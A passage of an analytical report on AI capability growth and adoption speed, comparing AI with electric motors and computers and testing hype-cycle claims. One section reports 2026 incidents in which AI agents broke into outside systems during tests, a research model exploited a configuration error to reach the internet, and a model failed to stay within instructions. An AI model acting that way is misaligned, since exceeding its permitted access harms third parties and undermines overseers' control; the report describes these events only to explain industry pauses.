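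Models without this kind of reasoning gained only 6 points a year on the ECI, against 14 for the leading models. Pre-training alone may have been giving smaller returns, as Sutskever believed. But developers were also putting their best efforts into reasoning models, so they had partly neglected the slower group.

The length of tasks that models can complete has grown even faster. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person, then finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. Understanding AI lists the results for programming tasks: 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024 and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The length doubled about every six months up to o1 and every three and a half months after it. The 12-hour figure is much less certain than the others because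 METR has few tasks that long.

Newer evidence comes from METR, which had access to Anthropic's internal data and staff for eleven weeks and published its findings on 5 November 2026. Using Anthropic's own version of the ECI, METR estimated that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and it credited most of it to Anthropic's use of its own models in research.

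This estimate includes models that Anthropic has not released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that someone looking only at public models could see one jump, at Anthropic's Claude Mythos, and an otherwise unchanged pace. That may be why Epoch's line for the whole industry is straight while METR's for Anthropic bends upwards.

METR also had reservations, which Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) summarises. The index favours tasks whose results are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Outsiders can't tell whether the company found new methods or got better at tuning old ones, and they would need to know this to decide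 whether this is an age of research.

### The part of the claim that is still open

None of these measurements refutes Sutskever, because he did not predict that scores would stop rising. He told Patel that current methods would "go some distance and then peter out", and headlines about the end of scaling followed. The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025) reports that he clarified his view on 28 November 2025, three days after the interview, saying that current methods would keep bringing improvements without stalling but that something important would still be missing. The evidence from 2026 counts heavily against the headlines but hardly against his clarified claim.

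The missing ability is learning from experience as efficiently as a person does. A capability index can't measure this well, because a model's score can rise either because it generalises better or because it was trained on more problems like those in the tests. Epoch AI has tried a more direct test, EBR-bench, which uses a complex board game. *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) reports that models struggled to learn from experience in it. This gives Sutskever some support, but the result comes from one game, and companies have released better models since.

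His claim that models a hundred times larger would be different, but would not transform everything, is even harder to test. Under the 2020 scaling law, a hundredfold increase in computing power lowers the loss by about 21 percent (1 − 100^−0.05), but the law does not predict what a model with that loss could do. Nobody has scaled a model by that much without also changing the method, and no company has a reason to do so.

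In his one dated forecast, Sutskever expects a system that can learn as well as a person in 5 to 20 years, or between 2030 and 2045. He gave no probability, so even if the system first arrived in 2046, it would be unclear how wrong he had been.

### The pauses of 2026

The leading companies slowed down in 2026 because of safety concerns rather than disappointment with their models. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. The next month, OpenAI found early evidence that its forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's safety rules.

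OpenAI announced in August that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, while it secured its research systems. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. OpenAI described this as temporarily slowing "the pace of scaling" and noted that some research continued. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the new precautions significantly delayed research, and estimates that monitoring added 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

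Anthropic also slowed down after some of its models broke into real organisations' systems during badly configured tests. On 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company disclosed that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

A second pause at OpenAI followed in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI set teams of agents to look for other ways out, fixed the flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October, but did not announce this until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI said the pause lasted 11 days, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*, so it began around 20 September.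 NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident to 2 September, which is probably a typo for the 20th.

At the end of September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its instructions in internal tests. OpenAI soon launched its replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra. According to the company's own figures in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model beats GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points on a test of professional work at less than a third of the cost.

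The two training pauses at OpenAI lasted about 25 days in total. At 14 ECI points a year, a complete standstill of that length would reduce progress by about one point, far less than the uncertainty in a single model's score. The pauses at Anthropic are equally hard to see in the data. Anthropic finished training one new model in August or September and another in September or October, while its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was publicly urging the industry to slow down.

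These slowdowns therefore have little in common with an AI winter. In the late 1980s, customers and sponsors withdrew because expert systems did less than they had hoped. In 2026, the developers stopped work because their models had taken unauthorised actions, and investors stayed keen. In early November, Anthropic was preparing for what might be the largest public share offering ever, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. A longer pause for the same reason is possible, but past AI winters would be a poor guide to when it might happen.

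### The four dates

The dates depend on whether people use a language model without noticing it or talk to one directly.

| | Idea published | Convincing demonstration | First sustained use | Wide use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside a search engine | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 |
| As a chatbot | 2017 | 2020 | 2022 | About 2025 |

By October 2020 Google was using BERT on almost every English-language search, which easily counts as wide use. The 2025 date for chatbots is an estimate for adults in rich countries, and firms have been slower to adopt them. The 2022 date is also debatable, because programmers could already use GPT-3 through a paid service in 2020 and get suggestions from GitHub's Copilot in 2021.

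Google's search engine took two years to go from idea to sustained use, which ties neural translation for the shortest lag. As with translation, the lag was short because Google was improving a service that billions of people already used. ChatGPT took five years and had no existing users, though people needed only a web browser to use it. Both lags look short partly because they are counted from the transformer. In 2003, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues published a neural network that predicted the next word, and counting from their paper gives 16 years for Google's search engine and 19 for ChatGPT.

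## How long working technologies take to spread

When Google put BERT into its search engine, users got better results without doing anything. A company that wants to save money with a chatbot usually has to change who does what, which takes longer. Economists' standard example of this delay is the electrification of American factories. The economic historian Paul David made it famous in 1990 by using it to explain why computers seemed to be doing so little for productivity.

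### Electric motors in American factories

Thomas Edison began selling electric power in 1882. According to *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983), a factory probably first used electricity to drive machinery in 1883, and reliable motors of more than one horsepower came on the market in 1885.

In 1899 electric motors still made up less than 5 percent of the power capacity that drove machinery in American factories, and only 3 percent of homes had electric light, according to *The Dynamo and the Computer* (David, 1990). Both shares took roughly two more decades to reach 50 percent.

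The table combines David's figure for 1899 with later ones from David and Wright (1999), *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*. The share for 1909 is an estimate, about halfway between the shares before and after it. The productivity figures are Devine's, with 1879 as 100.

| Year | Electric share of factory power | Output per hour worked | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
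| 1899 | Under 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | About 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | Just over 50% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | Nearly 80% | 322 | 75 |

If a quarter of factory power counts as wide use, electric motors reached it around 1909, some 26 years after the first factory used one. But output per hour grew only 1.2 percent a year between 1899 and 1919. It then grew 5.6 percent a year until 1929, and output per unit of capital began to rise after falling for decades. The large gains therefore came about ten years after motors were widely used.

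### Why the gains waited for new buildings

In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a metal line shaft that ran along the ceiling of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion from the line shaft to shorter shafts, and from those to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the line shaft. The shafts and belts turned all day, no matter how few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop the whole factory.

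The first electric factories kept the shafts and belts and replaced only the engine. In 1895, at a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, a single motor drove 1,200 looms through the old shafts. Getting power by wire from a dam upriver was convenient, but the factory floor worked as before.

Engineers then introduced group drive, which gave each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft. Unit drive gave every machine a separate motor and got rid of the shafts. Owners could now place machines in the order that materials passed through them, in a light single-storey building whose walls did not have to hold up heavy equipment. Materials moved faster, and a change in one department no longer stopped the others.

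But most owners already had a working factory, and David and Wright attribute much of the delay to the cost of replacing it. Suppose an old plant costs $90,000 a year to run. A new electric plant would cost only $70,000 to run, but interest and wear on the new building would add $30,000, for a total of $100,000. The owner saves $10,000 a year by keeping the old plant. Once it wears out, a new building of either design will add $30,000, so the electric plant becomes cheaper, at $100,000 a year compared with $120,000 for the old design. In this invented example, the delay depends on how long buildings last and hardly at all on how good the motors are.

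Cheaper power also helped. The real price of electricity from regional utilities fell substantially after 1914, and strong investment in the 1920s gave many firms the chance to build from scratch.

Other changes may also have raised productivity in those years. Mass immigration from Europe ended, and after 1920 industrial wages were 50 to 70 percent higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier, so employers had more reason to save labour. Henry Ford was also openly teaching other manufacturers how his assembly line worked. Two findings by David and Wright support electricity as a common cause. Productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 groups of industries, and output per unit of capital rose most where factories had electrified most. But nobody can measure electricity's share of the gain precisely. *Gains from factory electrification* (2025) notes that the original census returns from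 individual factories no longer exist, and uses records from North Carolina to fill part of the gap.

### Computers and the productivity paradox

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". This became known as the productivity paradox. David answered that an observer in 1900 could have said the same about electric motors, and that computers might need more time.

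He was right about the United States, where productivity growth roughly doubled from the mid-1990s until about 2004. The timing also resembled that of electricity. Alan Krueger's *How Computers Have Changed the Wage Structure* (1993) found that about a quarter of American workers already used a computer at work in 1984, some eleven years before the surge. But two cases are too few to establish a typical lag, and the lag for electricity is measured from a share of horsepower while the lag for computers is measured from a share of workers.

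David's argument was also compatible with almost any result. He gave a reason to be patient but did not say how long to wait, so a surge in 2010 would have fit his argument nearly as well as one in 1995.

The surge in productivity growth from computers ended sooner than most people expected. Syverson (2022) reported in a set of lecture slides, *The Productivity J-Curve*, that productivity growth slowed after 2004 in 27 of 32 rich countries. In Australia it fell from 2.2 percent a year to 1.2 percent. The slowdown continued while neural networks learned to recognise photographs and predict the shapes of proteins.

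### The productivity J-curve

One possible reason is that statistics miss much of what companies spend on putting a new technology to use. When a company buys a computer, statisticians record the purchase as an investment, but if its staff then spend a year redesigning their work around the computer, that year is usually recorded only as a labor cost.

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) worked out how this affects the figures in *The Productivity J-Curve*, the paper on which the slides were based. A company with 100 employees, each making goods worth $100,000 a year, might take ten of them off production for two years to reorganise the work. From the fourth year, all 100 would be back in production, each making 10 percent more than before.

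| Year | Making goods | Reorganising | Goods sold | Unmeasured investment | Goods per employee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | $10 million | $0 | $100,000 |
| 2 | 90 | 10 | $9 million | $1 million | $90,000 |
| 3 | 90 | 10 | $9 million | $1 million | $90,000 |
| 4 | 100 | 0 | $11 million | $0 | $110,000 |

Official productivity falls by 10 percent in the second year and rises by 22 percent in the fourth. If the reorganisation counts as output, the company produced $10 million in each of the first three years, so its productivity stayed level and then rose by 10 percent in the fourth. On a graph, the official figures dip and then climb, roughly like a J.

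Even the 10 percent is partly a return on the $2 million the company invested, much as the output of a new machine partly repays its price. Economists allow for such returns when they calculate total factor productivity, which compares output with all the labour and capital used. They cannot allow for an investment that nobody recorded, so they underestimate productivity growth at first and overestimate it later.

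For computers, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that American total factor productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9 percent higher than the official figure. That is a large correction to the level of productivity, but it does not explain the slowdown in its growth. An earlier version of the paper put the gap at 11.3 percent at the end of 2004, so the corrected figure grew about 4 percent more than the official one over thirteen years. This adds only 0.3 percentage points a year to growth, while growth in American output per hour had slowed by more than one percentage point.

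The estimate also relies partly on share prices. If investors value a company at far more than its recorded assets, they may be paying for well-organised work, but they may equally be paying for a monopoly or for hopes that never come true.

This makes the J-curve awkward to apply to AI. We would expect weak productivity figures if companies were making large unmeasured investments in AI, but also if AI were not much use to them. Only a later rise in productivity would distinguish the two cases.

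### Six measures of AI use

People who disagree about how fast AI is spreading often turn out to be quoting different measures.

| What the figure counts | Figure | Date |
|---|---|---|
| People who use generative AI at all | 40% of American adults | August 2024 |
| Weekly users of one product | 800 million for ChatGPT | October 2025 |
| Firms that use AI for any purpose | 22% in the United States | Mid-2026 |
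| Share of working hours | 0.5% to 3.5% in the United States | August 2024 |
| Revenue | Nearly $70 billion a year at OpenAI | September 2026 |
| Output | 30% more software releases | September 2026 |

The first and fourth figures both come from a survey by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, uses them to show how much the choice of measure matters. Four in ten adults used generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code), but most used it rarely, so it helped with at most one working hour in 28. The economists estimated that this raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percent, which implies that AI makes an assisted hour about 25 percent more productive (0.5 percent of hours × 0.25 = 0.125 percent). The hours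 figure predates coding agents and is almost certainly too low for 2026.

Early and later figures for ChatGPT's growth can't be compared directly, because the 100 million users reported after two months was an outside estimate of monthly users, while OpenAI's own figures count weekly users. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a follow-up from September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor note that the total had apparently reached only 200 million a year later, and conclude that growth had slowed sharply once the curious had tried it. There was a lull after the first rush, but it was temporary. By OpenAI's count, weekly users rose from 100 million in November 2023 to 200 million in August 2024 and 800 million in October 2025, doubling three times in just under two years.

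The results of firm surveys depend even more on the wording. Until late 2025, the US Census Bureau asked firms whether they had used AI in producing goods or services. The share answering yes rose from under 4 percent in the autumn of 2023 to around 9 or 10 percent two years later. The Bureau then began asking about use in any business function, including marketing and bookkeeping, and the share jumped to about 18 percent. Most of that jump must come from the new question, so a chart that joins the two series misleadingly shows adoption almost doubling within weeks. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) that the share rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months under the new wording alone.

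Large companies are further along. *The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, 2026) found that 40 percent of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of AI agents, compared with 27 percent a year earlier. Yet the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 percent. That share includes firms reporting even a small effect, and McKinsey sells advice on adopting AI, so it has little reason to understate the benefits.

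Revenue has grown fastest. OpenAI's annualised revenue (roughly, the latest month multiplied by twelve) rose from $6 billion in 2024 to over $20 billion in 2025 (*OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says*, Sherwood News, 2026). In 2026 it was reported to be nearing $70 billion (*OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*, Axios, 2026), and Anthropic's was reported to be above $65 billion at the end of July (*Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*, Reuters, 2026). Both 2026 figures come from unnamed sources. If they are right, the two companies together take in about $135 billion a year, which is about a tenth of one percent of world output of roughly $120 trillion.

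The benefits customers get for the money are harder to see. *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (MIT Sloan, 2026) describes a study of software developers by Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang. AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent, but software releases rose by only 30 percent, and downloads did not rise correspondingly.

Simple arithmetic can account for the first gap. Suppose writing code takes 36 percent of the time needed to produce a release, and AI makes that part 2.8 times as fast. The rest still takes 64 percent of the original time, and the coding now takes 13 percent (36 / 2.8), so a release takes 77 percent as long as before and a team can produce 30 percent more of them (1 / 0.77). Even if coding took no time, the team could produce only 56 percent more (1 / 0.64). The 36 percent is invented, but any step that AI doesn't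 speed up will limit the gain in this way. The downloads are a separate problem, since people don't necessarily want more software just because developers can make it.

### The case that adoption takes decades

Narayanan and Kapoor expect limits like these across the economy. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes three stages: the invention of new methods, innovation (building products), and adoption. In this report's terms, invention is close to discovery, and innovation is part of implementation. Narayanan's slides of the same name, based on the essay, split adoption in two. People first use a product individually, for instance to make a simple app, and organisations and laws adapt later. Each stage has its own speed limit, so faster invention need not speed up the rest.

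Their best evidence concerns decisions with serious consequences. They collected about 50 systems that predict what individual people will do, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most of these systems used simple statistical formulas that are decades old, and none used a transformer. Complicated models can fail in ways that testing doesn't reveal. The medical records company Epic sold hospitals a tool for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly detecting diagnoses that doctors had already made.

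They also argue that much of what an organisation knows is not written down, so a model can't learn it by reading. Each industry, and sometimes each company, has to find out by trial and error where AI helps. One of their examples is driverless taxis, which had to work well on easy roads before anyone would trust them on harder ones.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is weakest as a forecast where it claims that adoption takes decades, because that claim rests largely on electricity, computers and the internet. Those technologies differ from AI in what people had to buy, and the internet's lag ranges from six to 35 years, depending on the starting event. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that their thesis would hold however much AI's capabilities improve, and that it is almost a tautology for those who share their view of how technology affects society. A forecaster can use such a view to identify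 the causes of delays, but not to estimate how long they will last.

### The case that AI will spread faster

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who helped write the forecast *AI 2027*, replied to the essay in AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. He thinks the most eager users, rather than the most careful institutions, set the pace of adoption. A hospital that bought a sepsis tool needed meetings, a contract, technicians and training sessions, but a doctor can ask a chatbot for a second opinion between patients without needing a committee's approval.

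He cites surveys in which 76 percent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, 62 percent of programmers used AI for coding, and the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19 to 79 percent in one year. The legal increase is doubtful because a profession rarely changes that much in twelve months. The two surveys may have reached different people or counted different things as AI.

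Narayanan and Kapoor cite a lower figure for doctors. In a survey by the American Medical Association, only about 12 percent used a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent the year before. Many of the others who used AI did so for tasks such as transcribing dictated notes. Both surveys could be accurate, because a question about clinical decisions in general can cover much more than diagnosis. But Alexander's argument requires the use of chatbots for diagnosis to be common, and the Association's survey suggests that it wasn't.

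His more general point holds up better. Factory owners had to wait until their buildings wore out, whereas a language model runs on the phones and computers people already own, and users give it instructions in ordinary language. Unlike an electric motor, which could not redesign a factory, a model can also do some of the integration work. A coding agent, for example, can write the program that connects a model to a company's order database. This removes a large part of the delay for a company whose main obstacle is a shortage of programmers.

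An agent can write the connecting program, but managers still have to decide who may use it, who checks the results and who is responsible for mistakes. In 2025 OpenAI was sending its own engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere to help them use its models, which suggests that the models couldn't do this work on their own.

A technology can also be available long before most people use it. Reasoning models used the most important new method since ChatGPT, but almost a year after OpenAI added them to ChatGPT, fewer than 1 percent of users chose one on any given day. Most users went without them because they had to select them from a menu, and use rose dramatically only when GPT-5 began to pick the model automatically.

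In Alexander's forecast, however, the adopters that matter most are the AI laboratories themselves, followed by governments and armed forces, so his case does not depend on ordinary companies. Laboratories have skilled staff, face little regulation, and can use a new model before anyone else. METR's finding that Anthropic's models are improving faster mainly because the company uses them in its own research supports him on this point. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that better models won't remove obstacles that lie outside the models, though they concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself without people.

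### What each measure supports

User numbers and revenue support the view that AI is spreading fast. Alexander suggests that the simplest measure of how much AI matters to people is what they will pay for it, and few companies of OpenAI's size have more than tripled their revenue in a year. But revenue doesn't measure how widely AI has spread, because a few programmers running agents all day may spend more than millions of people who ask a chatbot for recipes.

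How fast firms appear to be adopting AI depends on what counts as use. If the share of firms that the Census counts as using AI keeps rising by half a percentage point a month, it would pass 25 percent around the beginning of 2027, just over four years after ChatGPT appeared. Electric motors took about 26 years to reach a quarter of factory power. But the Census counts a firm where one person drafts advertisements with a chatbot the same as a firm that has rebuilt its customer service around chatbots. A similar count of electricity use in 1900 would have included every factory with an electric lamp in the office.

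Working hours are the closest match to David's horsepower measure, because both track how much of the work a technology does or helps with. Electric motors supplied under 5 percent of factory power in 1899, sixteen years after a factory first used one. AI assisted with up to 3.5 percent of American working hours less than two years after ChatGPT's release. So even by the figure Narayanan and Kapoor use to argue that adoption is slow, AI spread faster at first than electric motors did, unless the true share was near the bottom of the estimated range.

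The evidence on output supports them much better. Software should be among the easiest industries for AI to change, because its materials are already digital, its workers use AI enthusiastically, and a coding agent can do much of its own integration. If the large increase in coding has led to only 30 percent more releases and no matching rise in downloads, industries with more paperwork, equipment and regulation will probably take longer. McKinsey's figure, flat at 37 percent, also suggests slow change.

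## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The time from first sustained use to wide use ranges from one year for language models in search to 33 years for computers at work. The table gives lags in years and approximate dates as single years, such as 1975 for "the mid-1970s".

| Technology | Idea | Demonstration | Sustained use | Wide use | Idea to use | Use to wide use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
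| Rule-based translation | 1949 | 1954 | 1964 | Probably never | 15 | – |
| Statistical translation | 1988 | 1990 | 2006 | 2015 | 18 | 9 |
| Neural translation | 2014 | 2014 | 2016 | 2018 | 2 | 2 |
| General reasoning programs | 1956 | 1956 | Never | Never | – | – |
| Expert systems | 1965 | 1975 | 1980 | 1988 | 15 | 8 |
| Neural networks | 1958 | 1989 | 1996 | 2015 | 38 | 19 |
| Self-driving cars | 1969 | 1995 | 2020 | Not yet | 51 | – |
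| Language models in search | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2 | 1 |
| Chatbots | 2017 | 2020 | 2022 | 2025 | 5 | 3 |
| Electric motors in factories | 1821 | 1873 | 1883 | 1909 | 62 | 26 |
| Computers at work | 1945 | 1948 | 1951 | 1984 | 6 | 33 |

For electric motors, the first two dates mark Michael Faraday's rotating wire and a motor shown at the Vienna exhibition. For computers, the first three mark John von Neumann's plan for a machine that stores its own program, the Manchester machine that was the first of this kind to run, and the US Census Bureau's first UNIVAC.

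### How long the AI methods took

Eight of the nine AI methods reached sustained use, with a median lag of 15 years from the idea. The ninth, general reasoning programs, never did. Leaving out such cases makes the typical lag look shorter than it is, so the last column below counts every unfinished case as a very long lag.

| Lag | Shortest | Longest | Median, finished cases | Median, with unfinished cases |
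|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idea to sustained use | 2 | 51 | 15 | 15 |
| Demonstration to sustained use | 1 | 25 | 6 | 7 |
| Sustained use to wide use | 1 | 19 | 5.5 | 8.5 |
| Idea to wide use | 3 | 57 | 15.5 | 27 |

The correction does not change the first row but adds more than eleven years to the last, because three of the nine methods have not reached wide use and two of those three probably never will.

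The starting date matters about as much. Suppose statistical translation starts with Weaver's memorandum of 1949, neural translation with backpropagation in 1986, and both uses of language models with Bengio's network of 2003. The median lag from idea to sustained use then rises from 15 years to 24.5, and the shortest lag rises from two years to 15. If those cases keep their original dates and neural networks start with backpropagation instead of the perceptron, the median falls to 12.5 years. All of these starting dates are defensible, so a forecaster could report a typical lag of either 12.5 or 24.5 years.

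Demonstration dates are a little easier to agree on. Dating the convincing demonstration of self-driving cars to 2007 instead of 1995 leaves the median at six years. The three methods published since 2014 are still the fastest when measured from the demonstration, at one or two years each, so the recent speed-up is not just a result of favorable starting dates. However, two of the three went straight into services that Google already ran.

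The nine cases are not fully independent. Four of the eight methods that reached sustained use did so first at Google or at Waymo, which began as a Google project. A company with less money or fewer users might have taken much longer to put them into use.

### What the sample leaves out

These methods are in the table because they are famous. Historians write about successes like AlexNet and spectacular disappointments like the General Problem Solver, but seldom about a program that a company tried for two years and dropped. With four more failures in the sample, the median time between idea and sustained use would rise from 15 years to 38, and with seven more, half of the methods would never have reached sustained use. The table also leaves out less famous successes, such as spam filters, fraud checks on credit cards and the route-finding in satellite navigation. Some of these probably spread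 quickly, so including them would lower the median.

The Semantic Web is one wave that most histories omit. In 2001 Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web, and his colleagues proposed adding data to web pages in a form that programs could reason about. A clinic's page might list its address, treatments and free appointments in a shared vocabulary, which would let a software agent find a suitable clinic and book a visit. The idea drew on logic and knowledge representation, the core of the older kind of AI, and set off a research boom that lasted from roughly 2000 to 2010.

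*Semantic Web And Software Agents* (Pitkäranta and Hyvönen, 2025) collects sixteen charts of AI's history from papers, blogs and talks and puts them on one scale, from −10 for a chart's coldest point to +10 for its warmest. The combined chart has a winter from 1995 to 2010, and none of the sixteen shows the Semantic Web or software agents as a boom. Part of the reason may be that the ACM's standard classification of computer science puts the Semantic Web under information systems.

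Hyvönen is a Semantic Web researcher, so he has a reason to want it remembered, and a rise in the number of papers doesn't show that more people used the technology. The agents that were supposed to book appointments did not arrive in those years, although the data formats survive in knowledge graphs, which are large collections of linked facts. Still, the omission of the Semantic Web is a reason to be cautious about the charts. Sixteen of them show these years as a winter, but their makers probably learned the story from one another.

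### Three summers and a thirty-year cycle

Henry Kautz's published lecture *The Third AI Summer* (2022) divides the history of AI into three summers separated by long winters. The first summer ran from about 1956 to 1966, the second from about 1978 to 1987, and the third began around 2012.

The dates in the table show no sign that methods advanced mainly in summers. The second summer contains only one of them, the start of XCON's service in 1980. The winter from 1988 to 2011 contains seven, nearly three times as many per year, including the first time a bank relied on a neural network and the launch of Google's statistical translation. Two of the seven fall in 1988, the winter's first year, and counting them in the summer instead would give the summer a slightly higher rate. With so few dates, neither result means much. Kautz's seasons describe money and mood better than technical work, and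 it is doubtful that the first winter accurately describes even the mood.

The scheme of seasons has no fixed length for a cycle, so no date can prove it wrong as a forecast. The first two summers each lasted about ten years, and anyone who had treated that as a rule would have expected the third to end in about 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT. But someone who believes in the scheme can say that this summer is longer than the others.

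*The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate* (Chauvet, 2018) describes a cycle of early triumphs followed by philosophical criticism and unexpected difficulties, "if not downright stagnation", with peaks around 1958, 1988 and 2018. In the first cycle, the triumphs were the perceptron and the Logic Theorist, and the critic was Hubert Dreyfus. In the second, two well-known attacks appeared in 1988, one by Dreyfus and his brother Stuart and the other by the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn. In the third, the psychologist Gary Marcus listed ten weaknesses of deep learning, including its need for huge amounts of data and its trouble with anything unlike its training examples.

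Three peaks give only two intervals, and the first is doubtful. Chauvet dates the first critique to 1958, but Dreyfus's long attack on AI appeared in 1965, which makes the intervals 23 and 30 years. Major critiques also appeared between the supposed peaks, including *Perceptrons* in 1969 and the Lighthill report in 1973. With so many critiques to choose from, it isn't hard to find three about thirty years apart.

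Chauvet's cycle can at least be proved wrong, because it implies serious difficulties in the years after 2018. Critics did return when the cycle implied they would, but stagnation has not followed. Language models, chatbots and driverless taxis all came into use in those years. One obstacle he took from the critics was working out what a pronoun refers to. If a trophy does not fit in a suitcase because "it was so small", a program must work out that "it" is the suitcase. By around 2020, language models were answering most such questions correctly. Other complaints on his list, such as the difficulty of explaining a network's decisions, still stand.

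### The hype cycle

Gartner, a firm that advises companies on technology, has published the best-known cycle since 1995. A new technology triggers excitement, rises to a "peak of inflated expectations", falls into a "trough of disillusionment", climbs a "slope of enlightenment" and settles on a "plateau of productivity". Pitkäranta and Hyvönen explain that the curve adds together a burst of enthusiasm, which rises and falls, and the slow, S-shaped improvement of the technology itself.

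For two decades hardly anyone checked whether technologies follow the hype cycle. In 2016 Michael Mullany, a venture capitalist, looked for a retrospective, found none and wrote one himself, *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (Machine Learning Times, 2016). He noticed that Gartner's first chart, from 1995, showed speech recognition close to maturity, decades too early. Among academic studies, *A simple interpretation of the growth of scientific/technological research impact* (2014) found that researchers had had little success in confirming the cycle by measurement. Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, looked for the cycle in Gartner's own databases and found inconsistencies.

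The most useful numbers come from The Economist's *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (August 2024), which extended Mullany's work. It estimated that perhaps a fifth of the technologies Gartner had tracked went from innovation through excitement and despondency to wide adoption, and that six in ten of those that fell into the trough did not recover. These estimates imply that out of 100 technologies, about 50 fall into the trough. Of those, 20 recover and 30, like home 3D printers, do not. The other 50 never have a trough. Cloud computing, for example, grew without a bust.

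By contrast, Kaivo-Oja found in 2020 that most of 151 emerging technologies followed the general shape of the cycle, according to *Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025). The results may differ because some studies defined a match more strictly than others. Gartner's analysts also decide where a technology sits on the curve and which ones to drop, so a study that relies on these charts is partly testing those decisions. The technology writer David Gerard points out that smartphones appeared on the slope of enlightenment in 2006 without any sign of having been through the earlier stages.

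Among the nine AI methods, self-driving cars fit the cycle best. They peaked around 2017, went through several years of failures and closures, and then grew rapidly. Neural networks fit only if a technology may go through the cycle more than once. Statistical translation had no public boom or bust, and general reasoning programs never recovered.

Generative AI seemed to be entering a trough in the summer of 2024, but business use of AI later rose. In June, Gartner placed generative AI past the peak of its hype cycle, according to 404 Media's *Generative AI Hype Cycle Is Hitting Trough of Disillusionment*. The Economist reported that shares in the Western companies leading the AI boom had dropped 10 percent in a month, and that the proportion of American firms using AI to produce goods or services had slipped from 5.4 to 5.1 percent. By late 2025 that proportion, measured by the same Census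 question, had nearly doubled, and OpenAI's revenue had grown even faster.

A defender of the hype cycle could answer that expectations fell even though use and revenue did not, or that the real trough is still to come. Gartner's curve has no units on its vertical axis and no fixed duration, so a defender can always give either answer. To make the curve testable, someone would have to make a specific prediction in advance, such as that investment will fall by half within five years of the peak.

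### Whether discovery and implementation take turns

Strict alternation is the easiest of the four claims to refute, because one period with plenty of both discovery and implementation is enough. Google was implementing one discovery while making the next. It was putting neural translation into its public service in 2016, and its researchers published the transformer in 2017. Similarly, in the 1980s, XCON succeeded at DEC and researchers revived backpropagation.

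The 1990s and 2000s are the only decades in the table that look like a pure age of implementation, with new uses and no new ideas. They look that way because the chosen cases leave out new ideas from those decades, such as support vector machines in the 1990s and Bengio's neural language model in 2003.

A looser version of the claim is that a period is *mainly* discovery or mainly implementation. Sutskever's account of where the largest language model companies spent their money after 2020 is a reasonable example, though it covers only a few companies for about five years. Applying the looser version to a whole field would require a rule for weighing a discovery against an implementation, which neither Lee nor Sutskever offers.

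### What does recur

In most of the slow cases, a method worked on a small scale long before a complement it needed was ready, such as labelled photographs for neural networks or staff to maintain an expert system's rules. Somebody can always find a missing complement afterwards, which weakens this explanation. It helps forecasters only if they name the complement beforehand and can measure it.

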